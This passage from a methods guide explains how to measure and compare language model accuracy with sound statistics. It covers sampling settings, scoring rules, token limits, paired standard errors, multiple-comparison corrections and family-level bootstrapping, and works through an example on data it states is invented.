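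The researchers also broke down the variation in scores on single questions by source. About three-quarters came from differences between tasks, systems and questions, and only about 1% from some whole runs being better than others. They could not explain the remaining quarter. Much of it probably arises because the same system solves a question in one run and misses it in the next, which an evaluator can see only by running every question more than once.

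### Settings that pass for reasoning

Two models can also get different scores because the tester ran them differently. In experiments by Hochlehnert and colleagues, changing the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8 points.

Moving one model between five computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Part of that range is probably due to chance, because if single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, ten-run averages from five identical clusters would typically span about 4 points.

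Hochlehnert and colleagues advise using the best temperature for each model. The tester should find that temperature using problems that are not in the test, which is also how the stopping point of training should be chosen.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined prompts, scoring and length limits in 29 open models. They put every question in 24 randomly drawn prompt templates with different wording and layout. They scored the answers in two ways. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only in the required marked box, while content scoring also accepted it elsewhere. Human raters read 215 answers that only content scoring had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct.

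#### Answer extraction

The choice of scoring method can make a small gain look large. When the prompt included five example questions with only their answers, average accuracy on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard rose by 21.7 points under strict scoring but by 1.4 points under content scoring. The share of answers in the required boxed format rose from 56% to 99%, which suggests that the examples mainly taught the models to use that format.

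The scoring method can greatly change a strong model's measured accuracy. When asked for only the final answer to GSM8K problems, Qwen3.5-122B usually wrote a bare number. Its accuracy was 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% under content scoring. Testers should therefore report both scores before and after training.

#### Prompt template

The template mattered less in a study by Ariel and colleagues, which measured how much each model gained from a chain of thought and compared the gains for pairs of models. In 92% to 96% of pairs, the same model gained more under two random templates. One template may therefore be enough to detect a large difference, but a close comparison needs several.

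#### Token limit

Eight of the models had a built-in reasoning mode, which averaged 85.5% accuracy on MATH-500 with a limit of 30,720 tokens. When the researchers cut the same outputs at 3,072 tokens, accuracy fell to 51.7%. Asking these models to think step by step instead gave 90.2% within the smaller limit.

A tester who allowed only 3,072 tokens would conclude that reasoning mode lowered the models' scores by almost 39 points compared with an ordinary prompt. The larger limit still cut off 12.8% of the answers. Models with few cut-off answers scored higher in reasoning mode than with the ordinary prompt.

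Search-based preference training can also lengthen a model's answers, so a tight token limit may hide a gain. With a generous limit, the trained model may do better only because it writes more. The tester should report the number of tokens each model used and the share of answers that reached the limit.

#### Thinking time

Comparing a model with and without reasoning requires a version that doesn't reason. Ariel and colleagues turned off reasoning mode in Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, and asked it for only the final answer, but 79% of its replies on MATH-500 were longer than 16 tokens. A judge sampled long replies from its mathematics answers, and all of them contained working.

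A chain of thought raised the model's accuracy by only 2.7 points compared with these replies. The researchers then began the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens, which left no room for written working. The gain over those answers was 16.0 points. Both figures are valid. A user who changes the request can expect the smaller gain, while the larger one is closer to the benefit of written reasoning.

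### The standard error of an accuracy

Even with identical settings, a score depends on which problems happen to be in the test. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the tester drew another set of similar problems. For one attempt at each of n independent problems, with accuracy A, it is:

standard error = √(A · (1 − A) / n)

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the tester repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

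Repeated runs reduce only part of this error. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME 2024, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.26 points, for a single run. Run-to-run variation alone would give 4.8 points. Because the squares of the two errors add, the choice of problems accounts for √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run error to 1.5 points but doesn't change the error from the choice of problems, so the standard error falls only to about 6.9. To reduce it much further, the tester needs more problems.

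When a model attempts each problem several times, the tester should first average its scores on each problem. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by the square root of the number of problems.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

If two models take the same test, a hard set of problems lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels in the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question. If dᵢ is the second model's score on problem i minus the first model's, then:

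- gain = the average of dᵢ over all n problems
- standard error of the gain = the standard deviation of dᵢ / √n

Suppose one model solves 140 of 200 problems and another solves 152. The second solves 20 problems that the first misses, and the first solves 8 that the second misses. The gain is 6 percentage points with a paired standard error of 2.6, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 11.1 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of problems would give a standard error of 4.4 points and an interval that includes zero.

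With more than two models, the tester also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs. If none of the models differed and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking require both pairing results by question and correcting for multiple comparisons.

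### Checking the published gains from search

Xie and colleagues reported their GSM8K results without error bars, but the standard error formula gives rough ones. Ariel and colleagues used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. The table applies the formula to the published accuracies, assuming that Xie and colleagues also used the full set and that the two scores in each comparison are independent.

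| Comparison on GSM8K | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level pairs against fine-tuning | 4.8 | 1.7 to 7.9 |
| Solution-level pairs against fine-tuning | 3.8 | 0.6 to 7.0 |
| Step-level against solution-level pairs | 1.0 | −2.0 to 4.0 |

Both kinds of preference training beat fine-tuning by more than chance would readily explain. The gap between the two kinds, which search might have added, could easily be due to chance.

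A paired test would be better, but it requires each model's result on every problem. The 1.0-point gap in the published scores is about 13 problems. A paired test would find it significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 45 of the 1,319 problems, which is unlikely because each model missed more than 250.

The 4.8-point gain is about 63 problems. The two models missed about 255 and 318 problems, so they disagreed on at most about 573. Even if they shared no mistakes, the gain would be about 2.6 paired standard errors, so it is statistically significant however their mistakes overlap.

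If two models disagree on 15% of problems and their true accuracies differ by one percentage point, a test needs nearly 12,000 problems for an 80% chance of a significant result. The GSM8K test set has about a ninth as many.

These intervals account for the choice of problems but not for random variation between training runs, which could favor either method. Xie and colleagues also trained another model, Llama2-13B, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.9%, a gain of 4.4 points with an interval of about 1.2 to 7.6. This makes it somewhat less likely that the main gain came from a lucky run. The experiment had no reported solution-level comparison, so it doesn't show whether the search helped.

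### Why to resample whole problem families

The formulas above assume that problems are independent, but rewrites of the same problem are not, because a model that can't solve the original will probably fail on most of its rewrites. If all six versions in every family always had the same result, 1,200 questions would carry no more information than 200. Treating the 1,200 as independent would then make the standard error too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

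Repeated runs create the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, cites evidence that accounting for repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error. The reanalysis of *GSM-Symbolic* accounted for related questions by estimating each template's difficulty.

A tester can also use a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the results:

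1. Draw as many families as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every version, every run and both models' results for each family drawn.
3. Recalculate each measure and the difference between the models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases for this reason. Keeping both models' results together also preserves the pairing.

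### A complete comparison on invented data

Suppose a developer trains one model on preference pairs from a search and a baseline model on solution-level pairs from plain sampling, using equal compute for both. The test has 200 families, each with an original problem and five rewrites that have the same answer. Each model attempts every version eight times, for a total of 9,600 attempts per model.

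All the numbers in this example are invented. The families fall into six groups to keep the arithmetic short. The table shows how many of the eight attempts were correct, and the figures for rewrites are averages over the five rewrites.

| Number of families | Baseline, original | Baseline, rewrites | Search-trained, original | Search-trained, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
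| 40 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline's accuracy on the originals is (90 × 8 + 40 × 6 + 20 × 8 + 20 × 4 + 10 × 4) / 1,600, or 77.5%. The same calculation for the rewrites gives 72.5%, so accuracy drops by 5.0 points.

The unbiased estimate of pass^4 gives an original a score of 1 if eight attempts are correct, 15/70 if six are correct, and 1/70 if four are correct. The baseline's average is (110 + 40 × 15/70 + 30 × 1/70) / 200, or 59.5%.

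To find the interval for the gain in accuracy, the tester compares the models family by family. On the originals, 60 families gained 25 points, 10 lost 25 points and 130 stayed the same. The average gain is 6.25 points, and the standard deviation across families is about 13.4. Dividing the standard deviation by √200 gives a standard error of 0.95 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 6.25 ± 1.9 points.

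The next table gives all results in percent or percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals come from standard errors calculated across families, and a family bootstrap would give nearly the same intervals.

| Measure | Baseline | Search-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 77.5 (73.1 to 81.9) | 83.8 (79.2 to 88.3) | +6.3 (4.4 to 8.1) |
| Accuracy on rewrites | 72.5 (68.1 to 76.9) | 78.8 (74.1 to 83.4) | +6.3 (4.4 to 8.1) |
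| Drop on rewrites | 5.0 (2.9 to 7.1) | 5.0 (3.6 to 6.4) | 0.0 (−1.6 to 1.6) |
| pass^4 on originals | 59.5 (53.2 to 65.8) | 77.1 (71.6 to 82.7) | +17.6 (13.3 to 22.0) |

The two models' accuracy intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is well above zero, so overlap between separate intervals doesn't show that two models are equally good. Ignoring the families and treating the baseline's 8,000 attempts at rewrites as independent would also have made the results look far too precise, with a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 2.2.

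### Which claims the numbers allow

The developer can claim that the search-trained model is more accurate than the baseline on problems of this kind, in both their original and rewritten forms. The model is also more likely to solve a problem four times in a row.

The rise in accuracy alone would have brought pass^4 to 68.7%, by the calculation used for *Sequent-Prover*. The actual figure is 8.4 points higher (interval about 5.8 to 11.0), so the model became more consistent than the rise in accuracy can explain. Most of the difference comes from the 40 families that the model used to solve in six attempts out of eight and now solves every time.

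The model solves more of the rewritten problems, but its accuracy still falls by five points when the wording changes, so the results don't show that it became less sensitive to rewriting. Given the interval, a change in that drop of more than about 1.6 points in either direction is unlikely. If the developer had decided beforehand that changes under two points don't matter, they could say that sensitivity stayed practically the same. Otherwise, they can say only that they found no change.

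The average drop also hides two opposite changes. In 20 families, the search-trained model solves more of the rewrites and the gap narrows. In another 20, it improves only on the original and a new gap appears. A developer could study the second group to see whether training taught the model to rely on familiar wording.

Before crediting the search, the developer should train several copies with each method and compare the two groups. Eight attempts per problem measure how much one finished model varies, but not how much results vary between training runs. The test also doesn't include unsolvable problems or check the model's steps, so it can't support claims about how the model handles such problems or whether its steps are correct.

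### What to fix in advance

A tester who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can usually find some measure that improved. In the example, the drop is 5.0 points for both models, but as a share of accuracy on the originals it falls from 6.5% to 6.0%. The tester could report an improvement by switching to the second measure.

Before running either model on the test, the tester should write down:

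- the problems, the rewrites and the rule for removing faulty ones
- the version of each trained model, chosen on other problems
- the prompts, temperature, token limit and scoring rules, including how to count refusals and answers that reach the limit
- the number of training runs, the number of attempts per problem and the value of k
- the main measure, and whether the drop is in points or as a share
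- the smallest difference that would matter in use

Naming one main measure limits false alarms, because each extra measure is another chance of one. With three independent measures tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A tester who wants to make claims about all three can test each at the 1.7% level, which keeps the overall chance at or below about 5%.

A small pilot on separate problems can show how many families the test needs. In the example, the change in the drop has a standard error of about 0.8 points with 200 families. Halving that error would take 800 families. Extra runs on the same 200 could not replace the added families, because they would not reduce the variation between families.
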